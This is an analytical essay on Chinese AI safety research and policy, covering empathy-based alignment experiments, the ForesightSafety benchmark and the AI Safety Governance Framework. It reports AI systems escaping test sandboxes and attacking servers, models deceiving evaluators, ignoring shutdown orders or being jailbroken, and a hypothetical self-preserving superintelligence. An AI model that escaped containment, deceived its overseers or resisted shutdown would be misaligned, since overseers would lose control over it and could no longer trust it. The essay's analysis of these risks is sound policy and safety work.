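*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiment on a story about Sima Guang, a Song dynasty statesman who, as a boy, smashed a large water vat to save a playmate who had fallen in. An agent moves around a small grid that contains vats and sometimes a trapped person. It earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 for each step. It gets no points for saving anyone or for leaving the vats intact, so a conventional agent would take the shortest route and smash whatever was in the way.

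To make the agent consider others, the researchers had it imagine many random sets of rewards for the grid and learn from its own moves how valuable each situation would be under each set. If the agent falls into a vat, it stays there until the episode ends. Because it can do almost nothing from inside, it learns that being trapped is bad under nearly any set of rewards. It then uses the same estimates to judge the other person's situation.

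Before each action, the agent compares the likely result with doing nothing. The total reward is:

reward = (task reward − α × damage + β × benefit to the other person) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)

Here damage is the average loss in the agent's own imagined prospects, and α (alpha) and β (beta) set how much damage and empathy count. Suppose smashing a vat causes damage of 0.2 and improves a trapped child's prospects by 0.7. If both weights are 10 and we ignore the tiny cost of the step, the reward is (−2 + 7) ÷ 10, or 0.5. Smashing an empty vat would earn −0.2, so the agent saves the child but leaves empty vats alone.

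In the experiments, on the four maps with a trapped person, the agent rescued them in at least 99.5 per cent of cases by the end of training. On one map it took a longer route so that its blow would break only the occupied vat. Without the empathy term, it rescued almost nobody. With the empathy term but no penalty for damage, it broke nearly all the vats on the simplest map, where nobody needed saving.

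This is a neat result, and the method builds on respected Western research on preventing AI side effects. But the agent has learned to increase another person's options, which is a poor substitute for understanding what the person wants. For example, a gambler who asks a casino to bar him wants fewer options, but an agent like this one would let him in. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the environment is too simple and that their method doesn't require the agent to understand morality.

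Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to imitate shared feeling more directly in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*. They built a network with only about 16,000 parameters, whose artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses, as brain cells do. When the agent meets danger, neurons that represent distress fire and its colour changes from green to red. Because these events happen close together, the network strengthens the connection between them. When the agent later sees another agent turn red, its own distress neurons fire and suppress simulated dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. Dopamine recovers when the other agent turns green again, so the first agent learns to help.

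The researchers could adjust the strength of this response. At an empathy level of 95 per cent, the agent helped in every episode, even when this delayed its own task. At 70 per cent it helped in five to nine of every ten episodes, and at 20 per cent or less it never helped. They also tested three agents with ten snowdrifts to clear. Each time a drift was cleared, every agent earned 6 points, but the one that did the work lost 4. The empathic agents cleared about 8.5 drifts on average, compared with 6.7 for the best rival method. This isn't much of a sacrifice, because the agent that clears a drift still gains 2 points, although it would gain 6 if another agent did the work.

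In a third test, a person bent the arm of one small humanoid robot, and a second robot called out "Stop it!" The second robot had already learned to associate a bent arm with simulated pain. The researchers fed the first robot's joint signals directly into the second robot's network, so it didn't have to recognise what was happening by sight.

Zeng and colleagues are too generous when they write that the two studies "initially" demonstrated moral intuition and reasoning driven by empathy. Zhao and colleagues chose the rule that an agent must never remain indifferent to others in distress, and deliberately gave empathy enough weight to override the agent's own task. The motive is "intrinsic" in the sense that the network calculates it internally, but people decided what to reward and how much. A different choice would have produced a selfish agent, as the tests at low empathy levels show.

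The design could also fail the same way as the program that closed complaints without answering them. The agent's reward depends on the other agent no longer looking distressed. In the grid, the agent can achieve this only through a rescue, but a more capable system could repaint the victim green or look away. In the snowdrift game, even fully empathic agents cleared fewer drifts when they could see only the squares next to them.

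### Why a machine with a self might be dangerous

If an AI has to feel harm before it can recognise harm to others, it needs interests of its own. The vat agent learns that being trapped is bad because being trapped is bad for the agent. A superintelligence that learned this way could conclude that being switched off is bad too. It might then defend itself against people while also protecting them from death, and Zeng and colleagues expect it to claim a right to exist.

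Their best defence is that "self" can mean something quite limited. An agent can know which changes in the world it caused without valuing its own survival, and developers might be able to give it that knowledge without making it value its survival. But this limited sense of self is not enough for the whole plan, because empathy, as Zhao and colleagues model it, requires something like pain. An earlier model from the group, *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, began by simulating pain.

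Another objection is that nobody can yet verify whether an AI has empathy. Zeng and colleagues accept that an AI could use theory of mind to deceive and manipulate people, and reply that affective empathy, firm rules and human oversight would have to restrain it. But a system with strong theory of mind and no concern for anyone would know how to appear caring. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) discusses a related technique, which makes a language model represent itself and others in similar ways. It warns that the technique can produce behaviour that only appears aligned, and that the technique works only if researchers correctly identify those representations inside the model.

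Empathy can also make an AI system easy to exploit. In a November 2025 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested their agent against another that could fake distress. Over ten trials, their agent carried out 124 useful rescues and 63 unnecessary ones, and completed its own task only four times. The unnecessary rescues stopped when it also checked whether the other agent was really in danger. The researchers admit that this check worked because the deception was crude.

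The objection about human authority is harder to answer. Zeng and colleagues want people to keep the ultimate decision, but they also want people and a superintelligence to revise their values together. If the two disagree about a revision, one of them must have the last word. Giving it to the superintelligence means people have agreed to give up control, while giving it to people makes the superintelligence only an adviser and the arrangement closer to ordinary alignment than its name suggests.

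Human values change, often for the better, and it would be a mistake to freeze those of 2025. Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that remain uncertain about what people want already allows for some change. Zeng and colleagues consider his proposal too dependent on human feedback. Their alternative would have people negotiate with an AI that could be far more persuasive than any human. In 2023, Zeng said that people had no protection against AI that exploits their weaknesses. Until people have that protection, their agreement to new values would not show that those values were good for them.

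Zeng and his co-authors write that there is "no guarantee" that superintelligence will live in harmony with people, and that failure by either side would mean failure overall. Their answer to most of the difficulties is to start early, while people can still correct the system. This depends on early training surviving later changes. Yang Yaodong's group found that safety training often doesn't survive them, because pretraining outweighs it. That is a reason to build in concern for others from the beginning, as Zeng wants, but it isn't evidence that such concern would survive recursive self-improvement.

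### Zhu Songchun's robots and Zhao Tingyang's warning

Zhu Songchun also wants machines to have values of their own. He left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He regards most large language models as parrots that repeat patterns, and would prefer a machine that works out how to solve a problem from a few observations, as a crow does. In 2024 his institute presented Tong Tong, a simulated little girl meant to act on her own values and notice jobs that needed doing, such as wiping up spilled milk.

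Zhu has also used the idea of two-way alignment, but in a more modest sense. In a 2022 paper in *Science Robotics*, he and his colleagues studied people who directed a team of scout robots. The robots had to balance several goals, such as saving time and exploring more of the map, but only the person knew how much each goal mattered. The robots proposed actions, inferred the person's priorities from which proposals the person accepted, and explained their own decisions. The robots thus learn what the person values and the person learns how the robots reason, but the person's values stay the same.

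Zeng would probably find this inadequate for a superintelligence that had outgrown its instructions. One advantage of Zhu's version is that researchers have tried it with people. It also makes clear who decides, but it barely addresses the case of a robot that understands a person's priorities perfectly and is not motivated to follow them.

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disagrees with Zeng more deeply. ChinAI's *The Bostrom of China* introduced him to English readers through a long essay that separates near-term worries about AI, such as the choices a self-driving car must make, from the prospect of superintelligence. In a 2019 essay on machine self-consciousness, he argued that the danger of AI lies in self-consciousness, not ability. People can control any machine that lacks self-consciousness, he wrote, but struggle to control even mosquitoes and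 cockroaches, which have only a biological minimum of it.

Zeng therefore wants to begin with the sense of self that Zhao Tingyang thinks people should fear in AI. The cockroaches in Zhao's comparison are hard to control because they are numerous, small and quick to breed, and a self-copying computer program could have the same advantages without being conscious. Zhao is right that a system with a self has something to defend, but a highly capable complaint-closing program might also resist being switched off, even without a self.

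He also draws on the Confucian idea that being human depends on social relations, a point that *Context and Inquiry*, the introduction to a book on AI by Chinese philosophers, attributes to both him and Gan Chunsong. In this view, people have duties because they are somebody's child, parent or friend. Zeng and colleagues start with an individual self and extend its concern outwards, but a Confucian might object that the relationships come first. A machine that nobody raised, and that will never grow old or need care, may have no place in such relationships, however well it reads emotions. Super co-alignment is meant to create these relationships later, through its shared principles, when the machine may no longer need humans.

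In Noema's *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song Bing reports that many Chinese philosophers trained in Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism are deeply concerned that automation and data manipulation will reduce human autonomy, and that life may lose its purpose, though she sounded untroubled by superintelligence when Hannas and colleagues quoted her. Zeng's society of humans and machines is one of several positions in Chinese thought.

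### The Beijing institute's benchmark

Zeng also heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which tests existing models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents tests for 94 kinds of risk, grouped into 20 categories. Seven categories cover basic risks such as privacy, illegal uses and agents that ignore instructions. Five cover newer dangers, including those involving robots and scientific research, as well as catastrophic and existential risks. The other eight cover specific fields, such as medicine and finance.

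The researchers tested 22 models and tried five methods of getting round safeguards on some of them. The models did well on the most familiar dangers. Most produced harmful content less than 5 per cent of the time when asked for it directly, but some did so much more often under attack. The rate for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose from about 1 per cent to 30 per cent.

To test for existential risks, the researchers described situations to the models and asked what they would do. The situations covered seven dangers, including power seeking, self-replication and the loss of human agency, in which people depend on AI so much that they stop thinking for themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for five models on this test and on two other parts of the benchmark. One of those parts measured whether models obeyed an order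 to stop during a long task, and the other whether they would carry out dangerous instructions while controlling a robot.

| Model | Existential risks, average | Loss of control and power seeking | Ignoring an order to stop | Dangerous robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 5 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 29.5 | 10.0 | 100 | 58.2 |
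| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.3 | 50.0 | 33 | 58.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 67.5 | 93.3 | 17 | 68.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best average for existential risks and the worst result of all 22 models as a robot controller. Tong and colleagues also place 18 of the models in a single safety ranking, which does not show differences like this.

Loss of human agency was the most widespread existential problem, with most models giving unsafe answers in more than 80 per cent of these cases. This result supports the philosophers' concern about autonomy better than the more dramatic worry about self-replication. This problem may also be the easiest to explain, since developers train chatbots to be helpful and a helpful answer often saves the user from thinking.

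Some of the scores are difficult to interpret. GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it rated an average of 61 per cent of its own answers on existential risks as unsafe. The benchmark measures "scalable oversight" with very hard science questions, on which nearly every model had a failure rate above 70 per cent. A wrong answer to a physics question may mislead a supervisor who can't check it, but it doesn't show that the model was trying to escape supervision.

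Tong and colleagues also argue that stronger reasoning can weaken safety. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 designed for long reasoning. Under attack, it produced harmful content 45 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary version. But it did better on existential risks, averaging 37 per cent against the ordinary version's 56. The results therefore don't support a general trade-off between reasoning and safety, and they offer evidence both for and against Zhou Bowen's hope that the two can improve together.

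The benchmark tests the part of Zeng's programme that concerns outside supervision. It counts any departure from human intentions as a failure, whereas super co-alignment allows a future AI to help revise human values. Tong and colleagues call for alignment deeper than avoiding forbidden words, which is consistent with Zeng's interest in a machine's motives. But a written answer about a dilemma reveals little about motives, as the results for GPT-5.2 suggest. That model gave no unsafe answers about loss of control and power seeking, a category that includes resisting shutdown, yet it failed every test of whether it would stop when told. Doubao-Seed-1.8, made by ByteDance, had almost the reverse results.

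The two tests use different situations, and the results for obeying an order to stop may contain errors, since two other models have scores of 0.11 and 0.09, which look like fractions in a column of percentages. If the results for GPT-5.2 are right, the test that interrupts a model during a task is more useful, because an operator needs to know whether the system will actually stop.

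## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the path into state documents

In a September 2024 speech at the United Nations, Zeng Yi showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, several Chinese groups seemed to be competing for that role at the time. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent the Chinese institute. None of these groups won outright, and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in Paris in February 2025, is a coalition of existing institutions.

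### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States had announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. The first public sign of Chinese interest came at BAAI's conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists, responding to Max Tegmark, welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. The next month, the Third Plenum called for its "AI-*anquan* supervision and regulation system". A senior official in Jiangsu Province then wrote in *People's Daily* that this required research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. His article was much more specific than the official explainer, which mentioned employment and privacy, but a provincial official doesn't speak for the central leadership.

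By the time of the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had AI safety institutes, and some of the newer ones were less concerned with catastrophic risks. When France and India announced theirs in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. Both followed Canada in dividing the work among existing organisations. CnAISDA copied this structure but returned to the first institutes' concern with catastrophic risks.

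Xue Lan's policy institute at Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads, hosted the launch. The document they presented calls for scientific agreement on red lines and for early warning of systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, ideas familiar from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The English version proposes early-warning "thresholds", as the Venice statement had, but the Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警), which is less demanding.

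The document also proposes that the international community should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading, an awkward aim for a country whose companies lead in open-weight models. In the *South China Morning Post*, Fu Ying, the former vice-minister of foreign affairs, announced the association to English readers and defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She accepted that they might be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes faults easier to find.

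### A network without a staff

CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research academy. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, another ministry body, which coordinates industry associations and has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that it may argue for development in a group where many people worry about safety.

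Tsinghua is the centre of the network, and the association's address and telephone number are there. Most of the scholars behind the association, including Yao, Xue and Zeng, had already signed international statements. Fu is its most visible advocate, though her name isn't on the website.

CnAISDA's main task is to represent China in discussions with other countries' institutes, and it also advises the government. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, who test models and study how developers could show that a system is safe. The American institute, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, also tests models. When Singer and colleagues examined CnAISDA that month, they found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget, and its website was only in English.

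Some members test models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports show, but they do so under their own names and can choose what to test. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the isolated environment in which the British institute was testing it. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) treats the episode as evidence that Chinese models can evade restrictions just as American ones can. That evidence came from a foreign government's testers, and CnAISDA had no comparable team.

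The association's relationship with the Chinese government is unclear. Fu wrote that it had government support but did not say which ministry had given it. Singer and colleagues think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. For English-speaking audiences, the association's name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts "development" first. The Chinese name also calls it a research network, which is a better description than "association".

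### Whether the association matters

CnAISDA's English-only website is the best argument that the organisation exists mainly for diplomacy. If it were meant to change how Chinese companies build models, it would presumably have a Chinese website too. CnAISDA lets Beijing take part in discussions about catastrophic risk without imposing tests on its own developers, and Singer and colleagues think the government probably supported it mostly for that reason.

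Even CnAISDA's diplomatic role may be temporary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation led by China would replace CnAISDA as the country's main body for AI safety governance. China did establish the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, describes it as Xi Jinping's bet that developing countries which can't afford the best American models will want to join. She wants to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it is gaining traction. Such an organisation would need to offer its members cheap technology and training, so it may do little work on questions such as how to test a model for deception.

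The argument that CnAISDA matters depends on its members. It gave official standing to people who had warned about AI for years, and Chinese academics with that standing can reach the leadership. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues take this as a sign that CnAISDA's members may be influencing the leadership.

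That is possible, but the timing is weak evidence. DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January, which gave the Politburo an obvious reason to discuss AI regardless of what happened in Paris. Xue also advised the State Council before the association existed, so any influence he had on the leadership may not have depended on CnAISDA.

There is better evidence that CnAISDA's members can adapt foreign ideas for use in China. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for dangerous risks, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. China's AI Industry Alliance, which the industry ministry guides, then drew up its own safety commitments, which seventeen Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Chinese companies were apparently more willing to sign domestic commitments than foreign ones. However,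 the alliance and CAICT did this work, rather than CnAISDA as an organisation.

### Three versions of the safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a better place to look for the scholars' concerns in official policy. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. The framework classifies risks and recommends measures against them. TC260 uses it to decide which technical standards to write, though it is not a law.

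TC260 has released a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework each September since 2024. It supplied the English text of the first version, which SESEC, Europe's standards office in China, reproduced in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). So the committee itself chose to translate *anquan* as "safety", although its own English name uses "cybersecurity".

| Version | Loss of control | Other main features |
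|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control | Risks from the technology itself and from its use |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first, and preventing loss of control is now a governing principle | Finer categories, grading of risks, and wider effects such as those on employment |
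| 3.0, September 2026 | Discusses models that deceived evaluators and refused to shut down | Agents and robots as separate risks, five levels of risk, and detailed procedures |

In 2024 the drafters wrote only that they couldn't rule the scenario out. In 2025 they still described AI acquiring resources, replicating itself and seeking power, but added that it might first make an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. This addition is important because regulators can tighten the rules as dangers appear if abilities grow gradually, but a sudden leap might leave them no time between the first warning and the loss of control.

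The drafters also added a principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". This goes further than including a scenario at the end of a list of risks, which requires no action, because a principle is supposed to guide all the measures that follow. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as evidence of growing concern about both loss of control and the misuse of open-source models. They describe it as a statement of what technical experts and policy advisers think. This seems right, so the document is less informative about what the leadership thinks.

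By 2026 the drafters had real incidents to discuss, and version 3.0 analyses cases in which models misled their evaluators or ignored an order to shut down, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. The site cites Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar in Beijing, who explains that agents and robots have their own categories because an agent's calculations can now have effects in the physical world.

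The new rules treat an agent rather like an employee. An operator should give it an identity and no more access than it needs. A person should approve its riskiest actions, though approval can become a formality, as with the first Beijing red line. When the agent is no longer needed, the operator should cancel its credentials and remove its running processes. This would help against stray copies if the operator knows where they are.

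Version 3.0 also covers many risks that a Western safety researcher would not expect, including threats to ideological security, "cognitive warfare", damage to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions. It even lists supply disruptions caused by other countries' export controls as an inherent safety risk of AI. Remler's complaint that Beijing uses "AI safety" much more broadly at home therefore still applies, although loss of control has become more prominent within that broad usage.

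Officials didn't emphasise loss of human control when they presented the new version to the public. None of the specialists quoted in China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What Version 3.0 of the Framework Focuses On") mentions it. An official from the regulator's technical centre says that China still lacks routine specialist tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source software and the strength of models' safeguards. Another expert explains that companies will assess themselves, outside bodies will verify the results and regulators will carry out spot checks.

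### Where scholars had a hand

The scenario in version 1.0 closely resembles the statement that Yao, Xue and other scientists had signed in Beijing six months earlier, since both mention self-replication and power seeking. But the drafters also included self-awareness, which the statement's five red lines don't mention. Fear of a self-aware machine was common in Chinese writing on the subject, including the 2021 paper by Gao Wen and Huang Tiejun and the work of the philosopher Zhao Tingyang. The drafters may have combined ideas from the dialogues with older Chinese ones, or they may have read the same foreign books as other writers on the subject, and the similar wording isn't enough to tell which.

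It is sometimes hard to tell who borrowed from whom. After version 2.0 came out, an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the new principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development. In November 2025 a report for the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organises, warned of uncontrollable risks in almost the same words. Concordia AI notes that Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led that report. Zeng had been warning of extinction since at least 2023, so the regulator's experts may have learned from people like him. He may also have adopted the regulator's wording because it was safe to use at the regulator's conference.

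The role of Xue, who worries about extreme risks, is better documented. He chaired the committee behind the non-binding ethical norms of 2021, which called for AI to always remain under human control. He was also the lead drafter of a paper on AI safety as a global public good, which was published in July 2024 by several Chinese institutions and was not a state document. Two months later, the Venice dialogue used the same idea as the title of its statement.

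According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote a commentary on version 2.0 for the regulator's website, calling the new principle a "major leap" and including humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework protects. Officials and companies often rely on such commentaries to work out what a short phrase requires of them, so a commentator can have some influence even if he had none on the original wording.

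Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) ("AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released") names two of the regulator's research bodies as drafters of version 3.0, along with unnamed institutes and companies. OhmyNews puts the total at 26 organisations. The clearest borrowing in this version is its guiding principle, "strengthen risk awareness and ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识、确保安全可控), which repeats one of the four points in a speech Xi Jinping gave two months earlier. Scholars may have helped to put the idea into the speech, but there is no public record of who drafted it.

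Two groups of legal scholars, one of them at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, have been trying a more direct route by writing model versions of a comprehensive AI law that they hope the legislature will use. In early 2026 both groups gave more attention to extreme risks. The academy's scholars want developers to monitor their systems for catastrophes that might follow from a technical loss of control, and want the same duties to apply to agents. If China passes such a law, researchers will be able to compare its text with the model versions clause by clause, but Concordia AI considers it unclear when or whether a law will pass.

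### Zhou Bowen and the standards committee

On 20 March 2026, TC260 set up a working group for AI safety (WG9) with Zhou Bowen as chairman. The committee had previously left most of this work to a group that also dealt with quantum computing and other new technologies. Zhou, who proposed the AI-45° Law, can now influence standards that companies will have to take seriously, so his appointment is stronger evidence of a scholar's influence than any similarity of wording.

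Zhou's four vice-chairmen come from the national cybersecurity emergency centre, CAICT, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates information security. They probably know a great deal about hacking and fraud, and may be less interested in superintelligence. At the first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks and to look for ways for countries to recognise one another's test results.

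Four days later, TC260 listed six priorities for the year:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing the maturity of AI security capabilities
- the safety of services in which AI imitates a person
- the safety of agents
- guardrails for AI systems
- data security and personal information

None of the six is specifically about loss of control. Standards for agents and guardrails could help prevent it, since they might require a system to stop when told or limit what it can access. But a simpler explanation for the interest in agents is the rapid spread in China, early that year, of an agent program called OpenClaw. By the end of March, the industry ministry, the cybersecurity emergency centre and the Ministry of State Security had all issued warnings or guidance about it. The ministry's advice, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", became popular on social media.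 Officials would probably have wanted standards for agents even if Zhou had never become chairman.

The regulator and other agencies followed with guidelines on agents in May. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and the user keeps the final decision. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a risk. The phrase seems to have the weaker meaning Zhang Bo gave it, as when an agent deletes the wrong files but its user can still switch it off.

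WG9's most important work may still be ahead. In January 2025 TC260 published a plan for standards to implement version 1.0 of the framework. By spring 2026 it hadn't updated the plan for version 2.0, and Concordia AI expected the update to be one of WG9's first tasks. If Zhou's group plans a standard for detecting self-replication or deception, developers will have a reason to test for them. Otherwise the principle of preventing loss of control may remain mostly a statement of intent.

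### Why a state think tank ranked loss of control lower

CAICT's November 2025 report contains the clearest official argument for putting other problems first. According to ChinAI, its four authors came from CAICT, the AI Industry Alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. They recommended ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved.

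They gave top priority to dangers that are both serious and likely in existing systems. They gave medium priority to chatbots leaking personal data, because such leaks are fairly likely but do limited harm. They thought self-awareness and loss of control in AGI would be extremely severe but unlikely in the near term, and that the technology was still immature, so they gave these risks medium-to-low priority while recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

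This approach has practical appeal. CAICT had also tested 15 open-source programming models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code from them in 32.7 per cent of attempts. A regulator with few inspectors can act on that risk immediately, whereas nobody knows what AGI will look like.

The method still undervalues rare catastrophes. In a hypothetical example, data leaks cost 100 million yuan every year, and an AI disaster that would cost 10 trillion yuan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The disaster's average annual cost is then 1 billion yuan, ten times that of the leaks. CAICT's third factor, maturity, makes the problem worse. The immaturity of AGI is the main reason to think loss of control is unlikely soon, so counting maturity separately lowers that risk's ranking twice for much the same reason.

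Its judgment about likelihood may also have quickly become outdated. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents weren't AGI, and people regained control, but the incident shows that a system can escape its restrictions without matching humans at everything.

CAICT had by then begun to take the subject more seriously. In February 2026 it added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark. Over the previous year it had published results only on false statements and programming models. However, the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and its first results were for agents that run on personal devices. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest. Since CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and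 a CAICT expert is a vice-chairman of Zhou's group, CAICT's cautious ranking may have as much effect on Chinese standards as the warnings of Yao and Zeng.

### Xi's speech in July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, calls the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Xi said China must attach great importance to the "endogenous and derivative risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The Politburo had asked for much the same measures in April 2025.

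ChinaTalk concluded that Xi had put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, is more careful. She told DigiChina that this was Xi's first known mention of "loss of control" (失控) as a danger specific to AI, although in January he had raised it about future technologies in general. She thinks "endogenous" risks, those that arise within AI itself, may refer to flaws in how developers design models. But she doubts the speech shows a concern with alignment as safety researchers understand it.

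Version 3.0 of the framework supports her doubts because it lists foreign export controls among the inherent risks of AI. If Xi was using the category in that sense, "endogenous" risks could include a chip shortage as well as a model with the wrong goals.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that Chinese leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of their speeches, but Xi gave it a prominent place in his. She suggests that Beijing could treat the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind, but needs to take it more seriously now that they are approaching the frontier and China wants to lead internationally. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic. Schaefer expects practical results, such as more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, though she notes that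 Xi also reaffirmed his support for open-source AI.

Party commentators have interpreted the speech in different ways. Two days later, a commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal, took up Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026) ("Let the Fine Horse of AI Run Both Fast and Steadily") gives biased algorithms, narrow sources of information and the misuse of data as its examples of risk, but does not mention loss of control, which Xi had raised in the speech.

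After the attack on Hugging Face, the same website published a very different article. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"), Zhong Yan explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole earth into paper clips because making them is its only goal. He points out that an AI can reach an outcome nobody intended through hundreds or thousands of small steps, so checking that everything it says is safe isn't enough. The rules that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021 also had this weakness. Zhong blames American policy for the incident and rejects giving up AI development, but he explains the technical problem well.

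The security services emphasise other dangers. On 13 September, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in a magazine that the cyberspace regulator manages. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that he was most worried about "hostile forces" using AI to spread rumours and turn public opinion against the Party. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* notes that he didn't mention human extinction. Chen's job is to protect the Party from its enemies, so he could hardly have put anything else first, and his article is not a reliable guide to Xi's priorities. It does show that senior officials can follow Xi's call for human control of AI while worrying mainly about who has that control.

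### Two essays in the Party's theory journal

The day before Xi's speech, *Qiushi* published an essay with a broader idea of human control. Arcesati reads it as a sign that the Party may want people to keep their judgment, their power and their role as the ones who act and decide, as well as their ability to stop a machine. She contrasts this with the Western emphasis on existential risk from superintelligence.

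A similar idea had appeared in June in *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party journal. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need"), its editors asked how people could keep their position as subjects. One contributor, Yang Jianlei, described AI as a new tool of production without consciousness or values, and treated panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding. In this view, the danger is that people will stop thinking for themselves, and there is little reason to fear that AI will acquire its own aims.

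The wider idea can be read in at least two other ways. It may include the narrower one, since people who keep their judgment and power will also be better able to notice that a system has gone wrong and shut it down. If they hand over one decision after another, they could lose control without any machine rebelling. Most models did badly on this problem in tests by Zeng's institute. The wider idea can also be read politically. Arcesati points out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology, so a call to preserve human power may amount to a call to preserve the Party's power.

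In November 2026 *Qiushi* published an essay with a much starker warning. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the essay describes an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. This is close to the danger that Gao, Huang and their co-authors described in 2021, and hard to reconcile with Yang Jianlei's view of AI as a tool. Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

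Others may see the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. It doesn't call for slower development, and some Chinese readers prefer to translate 智能爆发 as "intelligence burst", which could mean any rapid progress, not only recursive self-improvement. The warning about human survival is alarming with either translation. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so its editors may have wanted to show foreigners that China takes the risk seriously, although a theory journal written mainly for Party members would be an indirect way to reach an American president.

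The essay's effect on policy will depend on whether officials repeat its argument in documents that companies have to follow. If TC260 keeps to its usual schedule, it will publish the next version of the framework in September 2027, and the drafters will have to decide whether to include an intelligence explosion.

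## Calls to halt or slow development, and the replies from China

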